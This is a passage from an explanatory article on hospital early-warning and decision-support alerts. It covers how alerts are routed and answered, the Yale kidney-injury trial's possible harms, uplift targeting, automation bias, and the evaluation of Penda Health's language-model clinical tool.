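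|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Read the record, assess, consult the doctor | 3 hours | Remote nurse checks the record |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | Assess the patient | – | – |
| TREWS | Treating clinician | Enter whether it is sepsis | – | – |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Pick an answer, notify the doctor if needed | "Immediately" if notifying | – |
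| SCREEN | Nurse and doctor | Acknowledge, document, act if needed | – | – |
| Paging trial | Treating clinician | Finish the sepsis bundle | 3 hours | The page is itself the reminder |
| SEPTIC | Nurse, prescriber or both | Start or complete sepsis care | – | – |

Alerts should go to a role that is always staffed, such as the rapid response nurse on duty, so that they never go to a doctor who has gone home. Alerting several people at once is faster only if they know who should act first. Stanford handles this by requiring the nurse and doctors to talk.

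The deadline for responding to an alert depends on how much warning the model gives. Three hours is reasonable for a 12-hour forecast. It would be far too long for a model that alerts only after signs of organ dysfunction appear, as TREWS does at one hospital, because the patient may already need treatment when the alert comes. A hospital can run the model in silent mode to measure how long before deterioration the alerts come, then set a deadline that leaves time for treatment in most cases. The average warning time is a poor guide because half the patients may have much less.

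Even a well-run alert system needs a second recipient. Kaiser's nurses meet the deadline for over 90% of alerts, but with 16,000 alerts a year, that could still leave well over 1,000 late or unanswered. If the number were 1,600, a second recipient who caught 80% of them would reduce it to 320. In practice the gain would be smaller, because when the first person is too busy, the second often is too. The backup should be someone with a different workload, such as a nurse at another site, and the software should pass the alert on automatically when the deadline expires.

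The response path should specify whether someone must go to the bedside, which measurements to repeat and who decides on treatment, because "review the patient" can mean a glance at the screen. It should also let clinicians override the alert, or decide with the patient that more treatment isn't wanted, as Kaiser's does by including palliative care.

**Record of the decision.** The record has to capture what people did, not just how they answered the alert. When a nurse tells COMPOSER that she will notify the doctor, the software stays silent about that patient for 12 hours. If an emergency calls her away before she does, the record shows an answered alert, but the doctor knows nothing and no reminder comes until the next shift. An answer of "no infection suspected" brings the alert back sooner, after eight hours. Kaiser's remote nurses look for evidence that the assessment took place, and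 the paging trial's software checked whether the tests and drugs had arrived. Either check would catch an alert that was answered but not acted on.

For the woman on the surgical ward, a complete path might look like this. At 2.05 pm the software alerts the rapid response nurse on duty, who has 15 minutes to accept. If the nurse doesn't, the alert goes to the critical-care doctor on call. Whoever accepts must be at the bedside by 2.45, repeat the vital signs and speak to the surgical doctor. By 3.05 the record must contain either a treatment plan or a reason for not changing anything. If it contains neither, the software alerts the critical-care doctor again.

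These times are invented, and a hospital would have to adjust them to its staff. Meanwhile, the patient's own nurse must still call the medical team without waiting for someone to accept the alert.

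## When the added care does harm

The additive rule protects patients without an alert, but patients with one also get whatever staff do in response. If the response harms them, they would have been better off without the system.

A trial by the Yale kidney specialist F. Perry Wilson gave reason to doubt that alerts can only help. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), he said that this belief had been the prevailing wisdom.

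### The Yale kidney-injury trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in how well the kidneys filter the blood. About 15% of hospital patients have it, and they are roughly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but it raises creatinine in the blood, which software can easily detect. Many American hospitals and the National Health Service introduced alerts for it before anyone had good evidence that they helped.

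Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician opened a patient's record, software checked whether creatinine had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or by 50% within a week. If so, it randomly assigned the patient to either a pop-up alert or a silent alert that it logged but did not show.

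The pop-up went to everyone who could write orders for the patient, typically seven people, but not to nurses or pharmacists. It came back each time one of them opened the record. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis stopped it for 48 hours, but only for the person who responded. The pop-up linked to a set of ready-made orders for blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. The researchers left out intravenous fluids because they wanted only tests and procedures with minimal risk.

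Nobody asked the patients for consent. The hospitals' ethics boards approved the trial as minimal risk, which under American research rules means a risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. The alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and asking for consent would have revealed their kidney injury to the comparison group, spoiling the comparison.

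The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with a pop-up alert and 20.9% of those without one (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with an alert, compared with 63% without, and ordered slightly more tests. They also ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with an alert, compared with 34.8% without, although the order set didn't offer fluids.

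### Deaths at two hospitals

Overall, 8.9% of patients died within 14 days in both groups. The hospitals differed, though, and the difference followed whether they trained doctors.

| Deaths within 14 days | Pop-up | Silent alert | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
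| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | – |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, there was one extra death for every 14 patients with a pop-up. The pop-up groups had about 27 more deaths at these two hospitals than expected from the silent-alert groups, and about 27 fewer at the other four. Chance probably inflated both differences. Anyone who attributes the extra deaths to the alert has some reason to credit it with the reduction at the other hospitals too, which would mean it saved about as many people as it killed.

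The evidence is mixed on whether chance alone explains the harm. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before the alerts began at the hospitals where the harm appeared. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can form two groups in 31 ways, so a P value of 0.003 for one division is weaker evidence than it would be if that division had been chosen in advance. Multiplying the P value by 31 gives about 9%, but this correction is too harsh because the divisions overlap and teaching status is an obvious one to try.

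The patients with pop-ups at the two hospitals also seem to have been somewhat sicker from the start, since adjusting for age, illness and other differences cut the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 (interval 1.08 to 2.31). But two years earlier, 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals died, the same share as in the silent-alert group, so the gap did not come from an unusually low death rate in the comparison group.

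### What could have killed them

Extra fluids could have caused some of the added deaths at the two hospitals, because damaged kidneys may not get rid of the fluid and the excess can collect in the lungs. But they probably don't explain all of those deaths, unless fluid orders rose much more at those hospitals than elsewhere. Drip orders rose by about 4 patients in 100 across the trial, while deaths at the two hospitals rose by 7 in 100. At that rate, even if every extra drip had killed someone, fluids would explain little more than half of the added deaths.

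The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step. Adjusting for fluids barely changed the relative risk, from 1.58 to 1.59, whereas it should have moved towards 1 if fluids had caused the deaths. None of the other factors they tested (oxygen levels, breathing rate, scan dye, diuretics, visits from kidney specialists and the number of other alerts) explained more than 2.8% of the effect, according to the slides of Wilson's talk *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*. With only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, the analysis could have missed a modest contribution from any of these factors, including fluids.

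Distraction is harder to rule out, because hospital records don't show what a doctor failed to think about. The software generated 226,316 alerts during the trial, about 37 per patient, including silent ones. A doctor who stops to deal with a kidney pop-up may forget why they opened the record. However, doctors at the teaching hospitals got the same pop-ups, and their patients did no worse.

That suggests the doctor's surroundings matter. Wilson and colleagues suggest that larger teaching hospitals have safeguards, such as those against wrong drug doses, that catch a hasty order before it reaches the patient. Small hospitals may also have fewer specialists to ask. The alerts didn't lead more patients to see a specialist at any hospital, since about 24% saw a kidney specialist with or without a pop-up. Some doctors may have felt obliged to act, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit if they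 ignored a recorded warning.

No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis for further study, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", a stronger claim than their data support. The trial showed that this alert had no overall benefit and might be dangerous in some hospitals.

### Later studies of kidney alerts

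Wilson's group next tried an alert that made a specific recommendation, prompting doctors to stop drugs that may harm the kidneys. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of such drugs.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
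| Anti-inflammatory painkiller stopped within a day | 82% | 79% |
| Blood-pressure drug (renin-angiotensin type) stopped | 71% | 62% |
| Acid-suppressing drug stopped | 22% | 17% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death in 14 days | 23.1% | 25.3% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). The researchers found no sign that stopping the drugs caused more pain, higher blood pressure or more transfusions, so this alert looks reasonably safe.

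Among patients on acid-suppressing drugs, 27% had bad outcomes with the alert, compared with 31% without it. This result deserves the same suspicion as the deaths at the two hospitals, because the alert led doctors to stop the drug in only 5 more patients per 100. For stopping the drug to explain the whole difference, 4 of those 5 would have had to avoid a bad outcome because of it. In a mediation analysis, stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit. Either the alert helped these patients in some other way or the difference was largely due to chance.

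A third trial replaced the generic message with human advice. A doctor and a pharmacist from what Wilson calls the Kidney Action Team read each patient's record and wrote recommendations, usually within about an hour of the kidney injury. The trial covered 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. Staff carried out 34% of the recommended steps within a day when they saw the advice and 24% when they didn't. Mortality was 9.6% with the advice and 9.2% without it, and kidney injury worsened about equally often. Yet 78% of the 188 clinicians who answered a survey said the advice was helpful, so staff approval of an alert isn't good evidence that patients benefit.

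*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury worsened less often with alerts (relative risk 0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.99), but this result differed between the randomised trials and the other studies, and one retrospective British study supplied nearly half the patients.

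Chen and colleagues also found more dialysis with alerts, about 68 patients per 1,000 compared with 59, though they rate the certainty of this result as very low. Dialysis filters the blood through a machine, usually connected by a large tube in a vein, and can cause infection or a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The nine extra patients per 1,000 may have needed the treatment, but overtreatment is a real possibility because survival didn't clearly improve.

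In *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (2025), Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues studied the alerts that the Welsh health service attaches to laboratory results in ordinary practice. They used the same regression discontinuity method as the Stanford study. An alert usually appears when creatinine has risen by 50%. Among people admitted to hospital as emergencies, about 30% of those just below the threshold died within a year. The estimated effect of an alert was an increase of 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from 3.1 points fewer deaths to 4.7 points more.

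The Welsh study found neither benefit nor harm, but it doesn't rule out a few extra deaths per 100 alerts. Its result is also an average over 18 acute hospitals, which could hide differences between them, as the average did at Yale. In one of the eight Welsh health boards, laboratory staff telephoned the clinical team and asked for a checklist of care. The calls led to more repeat blood tests and more recorded diagnoses but had no effect on deaths or readmissions. In the community, doctors prescribed slightly more anti-inflammatory painkillers after an alert, the opposite of what the guidelines recommend.

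*Heterogenous effect of automated alerts on mortality* (Wissel, Percy and colleagues, December 2025) re-examines who is harmed. Syfrah's copy of the Yale trial's registry entry lists it as a related publication. Reanalysing old trial data can suggest which patients or hospitals are at risk, but confirming the pattern requires data from patients who weren't in that analysis.

### Targeting by benefit instead of risk

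Most alert systems choose patients by risk, but the patients most likely to have a bad outcome are often not those with the most to gain. At UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, software warns doctors who order certain drugs for patients with a long QT interval, a feature of the heart tracing that can precede a fatal rhythm. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Rosenberg, 2025) examined 178,097 hospital stays. The alert correctly identified high-risk patients, whose odds of a dangerously long interval after the drug were more than twice those of others. But the risk of such an interval did not fall after UCHealth introduced the alerts.

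Mortality was higher after UCHealth switched on the alerts, most of them in 2016. This is weak evidence of harm, because the data run to 2024 and so include the Covid-19 pandemic.

In the randomised trial *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, a high score from a machine-learning model triggered an early visit from a kidney specialist. The score found patients at high risk (38.9% of those enrolled developed kidney injury), but the visits made no measurable difference. Ward doctors seldom followed the specialists' advice.

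Uplift modelling tries to predict which patients an alert will help. As *Uplift modeling to determine which fluid-norepinephrine regime* explains, an ordinary model predicts a patient's outcome, while an uplift model predicts how much a different treatment would change it. For an alert:

Uplift = risk of a bad outcome without the alert − risk of a bad outcome with the alert

Both risks are for patients with the same characteristics, such as age, sex and creatinine. Take three invented types of patient:

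| Patient | Risk without alert | Risk with alert | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dying of advanced cancer | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B: on a drug that harms the kidneys | 15% | 10% | +5 points |
| C: heart failure, easily overloaded with fluid | 25% | 28% | −3 points |

A hospital that sends alerts for the two riskiest types will choose A and C and cause 3 extra bad outcomes for every 100 patients like C. If it sends alerts only for B, it prevents 5 bad outcomes for every 100 patients like B.

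Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an alert, so an uplift model has to learn from a trial that assigned alerts at random. The simplest method fits one model to the patients who had alerts and another to those who didn't. Each model predicts a new patient's risk of a bad outcome, and the uplift is the predicted risk without an alert minus the predicted risk with one. This estimate includes the errors of both models, which is a serious weakness when the effect of an alert is a few percentage points at most.

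Researchers trained three uplift models on 70% of the 2,278 patients from an earlier randomised trial of kidney alerts, which had found no overall effect from the alerts, and tested the models on the rest. Alerts lowered the median change in creatinine by 5.3% among test patients with high uplift scores and raised it by 5.3% among those with low scores. A model that ranked patients by risk couldn't separate the two groups. Older patients, women and those with lower creatinine tended to have high uplift scores.

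If the models are right, a benefit and a harm of the same size cancelled out in the trial's overall result. The test group had only about 680 patients, though, and a small shift in creatinine matters much less than dialysis or death.

Yale then tested uplift targeting on new patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial of 2,046 patients at four teaching hospitals. In one group, the software sent alerts only for patients whose estimated chance of benefiting was above 50%. In the other, it sent alerts only for those below 50%. This design gives a strong contrast, but it has no group without alerts. If alerts harm low-scoring patients and do nothing for the others, the first group will do better even though switching the alerts off would be just as good. The trial also left out non-teaching hospitals, where the deaths had occurred. Yale posted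 results to the registry in October 2025, but Syfrah's copy of the entry omits the figures.

Uplift targeting is compatible with the additive rule as long as patients with low scores keep all their existing care. The hospital withholds only a message that it expects to be useless or harmful.

### Unneeded antibiotics after sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts can lead to stronger treatment than most kidney alerts do. In the 400-patient ward example, the lower threshold produced about 20 false alerts and 4 true ones a day. If these were sepsis alerts and doctors gave antibiotics to a quarter of the patients flagged by mistake, about 5 people a day would get drugs they didn't need, more than the 4 flagged correctly.

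Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe bowel infections. They also favour resistant bacteria, which can spread to patients who never had an alert. Stopping the drugs once tests come back negative limits the harm, and doctors often did this in the trial in which clinicians were paged about unfinished sepsis care.

Recent data on antibiotic use look better than this example suggests. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers one American-style deployment of Epic's sepsis model. It compares 14,254 hospital stays in the four months after clinicians could see the sepsis model with what statistical models predicted from 86,884 earlier stays.

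| | Predicted without alerts | Observed with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Harm from overtreatment | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| Prolonged stay | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Died in hospital | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The study attributes better outcomes and fewer antibiotics to the alert system. But deaths fell by a third, far more than the 15% in the SCREEN trial, which randomised wards. Sepsis was also less common in the later period. The more likely explanation is that the later patients were less ill than the statistical models assumed, so they would have needed fewer antibiotics even without the alert system.

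The figures are still mildly reassuring, since a large increase in antibiotic use would probably have shown up in them, but a smaller one might not have. If alerts led to unneeded antibiotics for 1 patient in 100, the increase would be hard to detect in a total of over 40%. A hospital could measure it better by showing alerts for a random half of the patients who cross the threshold, then counting how many in each half start antibiotics and turn out to have no infection.

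### Can an alert be minimal risk?

In his talk on the Kidney Action Team, Wilson lists four situations in which an alert cannot work:

- The clinician already knows about the problem.
- The clinician doesn't care about it.
- The clinician has no specific action to take.
- The action doesn't change the outcome.

Any one of these obstacles is enough to make an alert useless. The first applied to the painkiller alerts, because doctors were already stopping the drugs in 79% of patients. The third applied to the original Yale pop-up, which named a diagnosis and recommended no treatment. The fourth seems to apply to the blood-pressure drugs, since doctors stopped them more often and patients did no better. Wilson thinks most doctors do care about kidney injury and that the main obstacles are the last two.

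An alert takes up a doctor's attention even when the doctor already knows about the problem, and it can prompt a doctor who has no good treatment to try a bad one. If the hospital can't name an effective action to take in response, the alert has no expected benefit but still carries these risks. It is wrong to call such an alert minimal risk because it only provides information, since information with no useful response has the least benefit to offset its harms.

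An alert's risk depends on what staff are likely to do in response, so an ethics board should judge that response along with the message. An alert that asks a specialist to look at a scan is close to minimal risk. The risk is higher when an alert may lead to fluids, antibiotics or dialysis, even if the order set leaves them out, because clinicians may still order them, as they did with extra fluids at Yale.

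Not every trial of an alert needs signed consent. If the Yale trial had required it, the trial would have lost its comparison group, and hospitals would have kept using kidney alerts without learning that they might be dangerous. There are less drastic protections. Yale's later uplift trial excluded patients who had opted out of research on their electronic records, which at least lets people refuse in advance. Safety boards can also check deaths at each hospital. The original trial's board reviewed the data four times, but only for all the hospitals combined, and those death rates showed no sign of a problem. Checking each hospital would produce more false alarms, so the board would need a stricter limit for stopping the trial.

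The same caution is needed outside research, where it is usually missing. A hospital that switches on a kidney alert for all its patients generally needs no ethics approval or safety board, and it has no silent-alert group to compare against to detect extra deaths.

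## Automation bias: following wrong alerts and trusting silence

The additive rule can also fail for patients who never have an alert, because staff may look less carefully once the software is there. At noon on the surgical ward, say, the woman's nurse thinks she looks flushed. Before the hospital had the software, the nurse would have taken her temperature early. Now the nurse sees no alert and waits until 2 pm, so the check is two hours later than it would have been, even though nobody cancelled one.

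In *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) describes a similar scene where a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system flagged nothing. Limongi thinks the scene would be familiar in any Latin American hospital, but the article is an editorial and has no data on how often this happens.

The nurse in both scenes made an omission error. These errors are harder to catch than commission errors, such as starting antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert. The false alert leaves a record and a colleague may question the treatment, but nothing prompts anyone to question the absence of an alert.

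### Two explanations for over-reliance

One explanation is that people rely on the aid because accepting its answer takes less effort than working one out. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. If so, the nurse wondered whether her patient was ill and took the blank screen to mean no.

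The other explanation is that people have limited attention and direct it where they think it is needed. According to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, the problem gets worse when people are tired or have several tasks at once. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable. On this account, the nurse never wondered about her patient, because she was busy with another patient the software had flagged.

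The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people take shortcuts, they will do so even with one task and plenty of time, and making checking easier should help. If attention is the problem, giving staff less to do should help. Neither explanation fully accounts for an earlier finding that some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

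### The prescribing experiment

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Every patient's drug list included one drug that would be dangerous for that patient, and the student had to leave it out and prescribe the rest.

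The students knew that the system had no alerts for three of the patients. It correctly warned of the dangerous drug for another three. For the last three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

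The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. The students still made both kinds of error in most of the cases with wrong alerts.

The first row comes close to measuring trust in silence. No warning appeared for the dangerous drug under either "no alerts" or "wrong alerts", but the students missed it far more often when they believed that software was checking. Some of the 29-point difference may be due to distraction by the false warning about another drug, since the experiment had no cases in which the system was simply silent.

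The researchers also tested whether busier students relied more on the alerts. They interrupted some cases with a dose calculation and made others more complex, with 17 pieces of information instead of 6. Neither change significantly increased students' errors when the alerts were wrong. This favours the shortcut explanation, though one interruption at a computer only weakly simulates the workload of a night shift.

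The same figures show how good an aid must be to help people who rely on it this much. Of 100 dangerous prescriptions, students miss 49 with no aid. With an aid, they miss 8.3% of those it flags and 77.8% of those it doesn't:

Missed per 100 = 8.3 × sensitivity + 77.8 × (1 − sensitivity)

| Sensitivity of the aid | Missed though flagged | Missed and not flagged | Total missed | Compared with no aid |
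|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 | 52 | 55 | 6 more |
| 41% | 3 | 46 | 49 | Same |
| 60% | 5 | 31 | 36 | 13 fewer |
| 80% | 7 | 16 | 22 | 27 fewer |

The gain formula gives a negative result below a sensitivity of about 41%, because the newly missed cases outnumber the extra ones caught. The first Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% at Michigan. Experienced staff probably learn to rely less on an aid that misses most cases, so this doesn't show that the model harmed patients there. The students had little time to learn that, and only 7 of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. But a hospital can't assume that a weak model is harmless just because its alerts only add care.

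Experience only partly protects readers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. A real product with that error rate would probably soon lose its users' trust, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals.

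Over-reliance occurs with real products. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### When the software declines to answer

One apparent solution, called selective prediction, is to have the software withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Researchers have mostly tested this in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction does just as well as one who has no software.

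In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. They prepared 45 cases from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The possible causes were pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics, which remove excess fluid; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease treated with steroids. Each patient could have any combination of these causes, or none of them. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right answers.

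Each clinician treated nine patients in an online survey, the first three without software. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the same scores except where the model was likely to mislead them. In those cases, they saw the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the right answers to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold. They included some correct predictions, about 11% of the 28, because no real system would identify its own mistakes perfectly.

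The results below cover only those 28 predictions.

| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians perform worse on every measure. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without software, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, 11 percentage points more than without the software. A simulation would have predicted no increase in missed treatments.

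Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the model deferred to them as when it gave them a wrong prediction. For patients who needed a treatment, the wrong prediction was usually that the condition was unlikely. So the clinicians seem to have interpreted "the model defers to you" much like "unlikely".

This happened even though the researchers had checked that the clinicians understood the message. To continue, everyone in that group had to select the statement that the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that the clinician should decide alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken the deferral as a sign of no disease, and that the displayed scores made the other conditions come to mind more easily. For example, a patient might have both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model might score heart failure at 85 and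 defer on pneumonia. The doctor then has an explanation for the breathlessness, gives a diuretic and may stop looking for other causes.

Abstaining is therefore different from having no system. A clinician who sees scores for two conditions and a blank for the third starts from the scores, whereas one with no software has to consider all three equally. An alert system puts staff in a similar position, because a tool that looks only for sepsis effectively abstains on strokes and bleeding, usually without a message to remind them of this.

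Every clinician did the cases without software first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in missed treatments, although it would probably have changed the rate of unneeded treatments too. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals for missed treatments of 22% to 42% without software and 31% to 53% with deferral. The difference in overall accuracy, 62% versus 55%, could be due to chance.

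The survey also differed from work on a ward. It took clinicians about 20 minutes, and they received a $50 gift card. They couldn't go back to the patient that evening, no nurse could object to the plan, and no laboratory result could show the next morning that it was wrong. Doctors might be more careful when the stakes are real, but they also have less time on a ward. And because the survey always showed a message, it didn't test how they respond to the blank screen that most alert systems leave when there is no alert.

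### Faulty advice from language models

Language models bring a new difficulty because they can give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes over-reliance more likely, but found no study that tested it directly.

Several studies have tested the effect of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious mistakes inserted. Those given the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

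Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the faulty advice affected only those who read it, the difference among them would be closer to 17 points than 12. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a larger simulated study, in which wrong recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

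*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, tested software in conditions closer to real practice. The software made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and the researchers again saw signs of over-reliance. Advice this early may do more harm than an alert at the end, because it can influence which questions the physician asks.

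All these physicians received advice about a patient they were already thinking about. None of the experiments shows what they would do if software that usually flagged mistakes gave no alert.

### The green tick at Penda Health

A tool used in Kenyan clinics gives that kind of reassurance. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Within a few seconds, the tool shows a red, yellow or green signal. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, yellow rings a small bell, and green is a tick that means no concerns.

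The first design had no green tick. Penda added it because clinicians kept waiting in case a yellow or red signal was coming (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tick confirms that the software is running, so clinicians can tell a low score from a failure. It also indicates that the clinician's work is fine, and the tool is often wrong about that.

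In the 2025 study, Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the rest it ran in silent mode. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 6 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

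The physicians' ratings also show how often each signal was right.

| Final signal | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Mistakes in diagnosis or treatment were less likely when the tick was green, but one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments with a green tick still had a serious flaw. For tests, the colour was unrelated to the odds of a mistake. Some of these errors are debatable, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance.

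These figures measure the tool's mistakes, not how clinicians react to the tick, because Korom and colleagues pooled visits where clinicians saw the signal with visits where it was hidden. To test whether the tick makes clinicians careless, researchers could compare the two groups among visits whose first signal was green. Using the last signal would distort the comparison because many visits that ended in green started in red, and clinicians who saw the red signal had corrected something. If the group who saw the tick made more errors, the tick would be doing harm.

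Errors fell overall, so any new mistakes under green must have been fewer than the ones the tool prevented. Three patient safety reports still describe problems for which the tool suggested no safer alternative: a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a missed positive test for a stomach infection.

In a fourth case, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died during the first weeks of the study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. If they didn't appear, the clinician saw no warning even though the system had detected the danger.

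Clinicians were also slow to act on the alerts they did see. For the first month, they left about as many visits in red as colleagues who couldn't see the signals. Penda then coached them, named champions in each clinic and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The share of visits left in red dropped to 20%, against 40% in the comparison group. The same staff can ignore warnings and also assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears, so a high override rate doesn't show that a hospital is safe from over-reliance.

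Ranking clinicians by how rarely they end a visit with a red signal also penalises those who are right to override the software. One clinician complained of getting red signals for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient vomited everything.

### Harmful advice in live care

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured commission errors more directly, using the tool's 2024 version, which clinicians had to consult by clicking a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes, although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. In 118 other visits, the advice removed a risk that had been in the clinician's first notes.

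Penda's own audit of the 2024 version examined 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, a sample of that size would contain no unsafe advice about 3 times in 10,000. Either the two panels used different standards or the tool's advice got worse, and both possibilities are reasons for a hospital to be wary of relying on a small internal audit.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the traffic-light version from April to July 2025 and published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failure included coming back still ill, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

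After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. A result that depends this much on adjustment is weak evidence of benefit, and the trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, however. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer credits the tool with her decision to refer an infant who turned out to have a heart defect.

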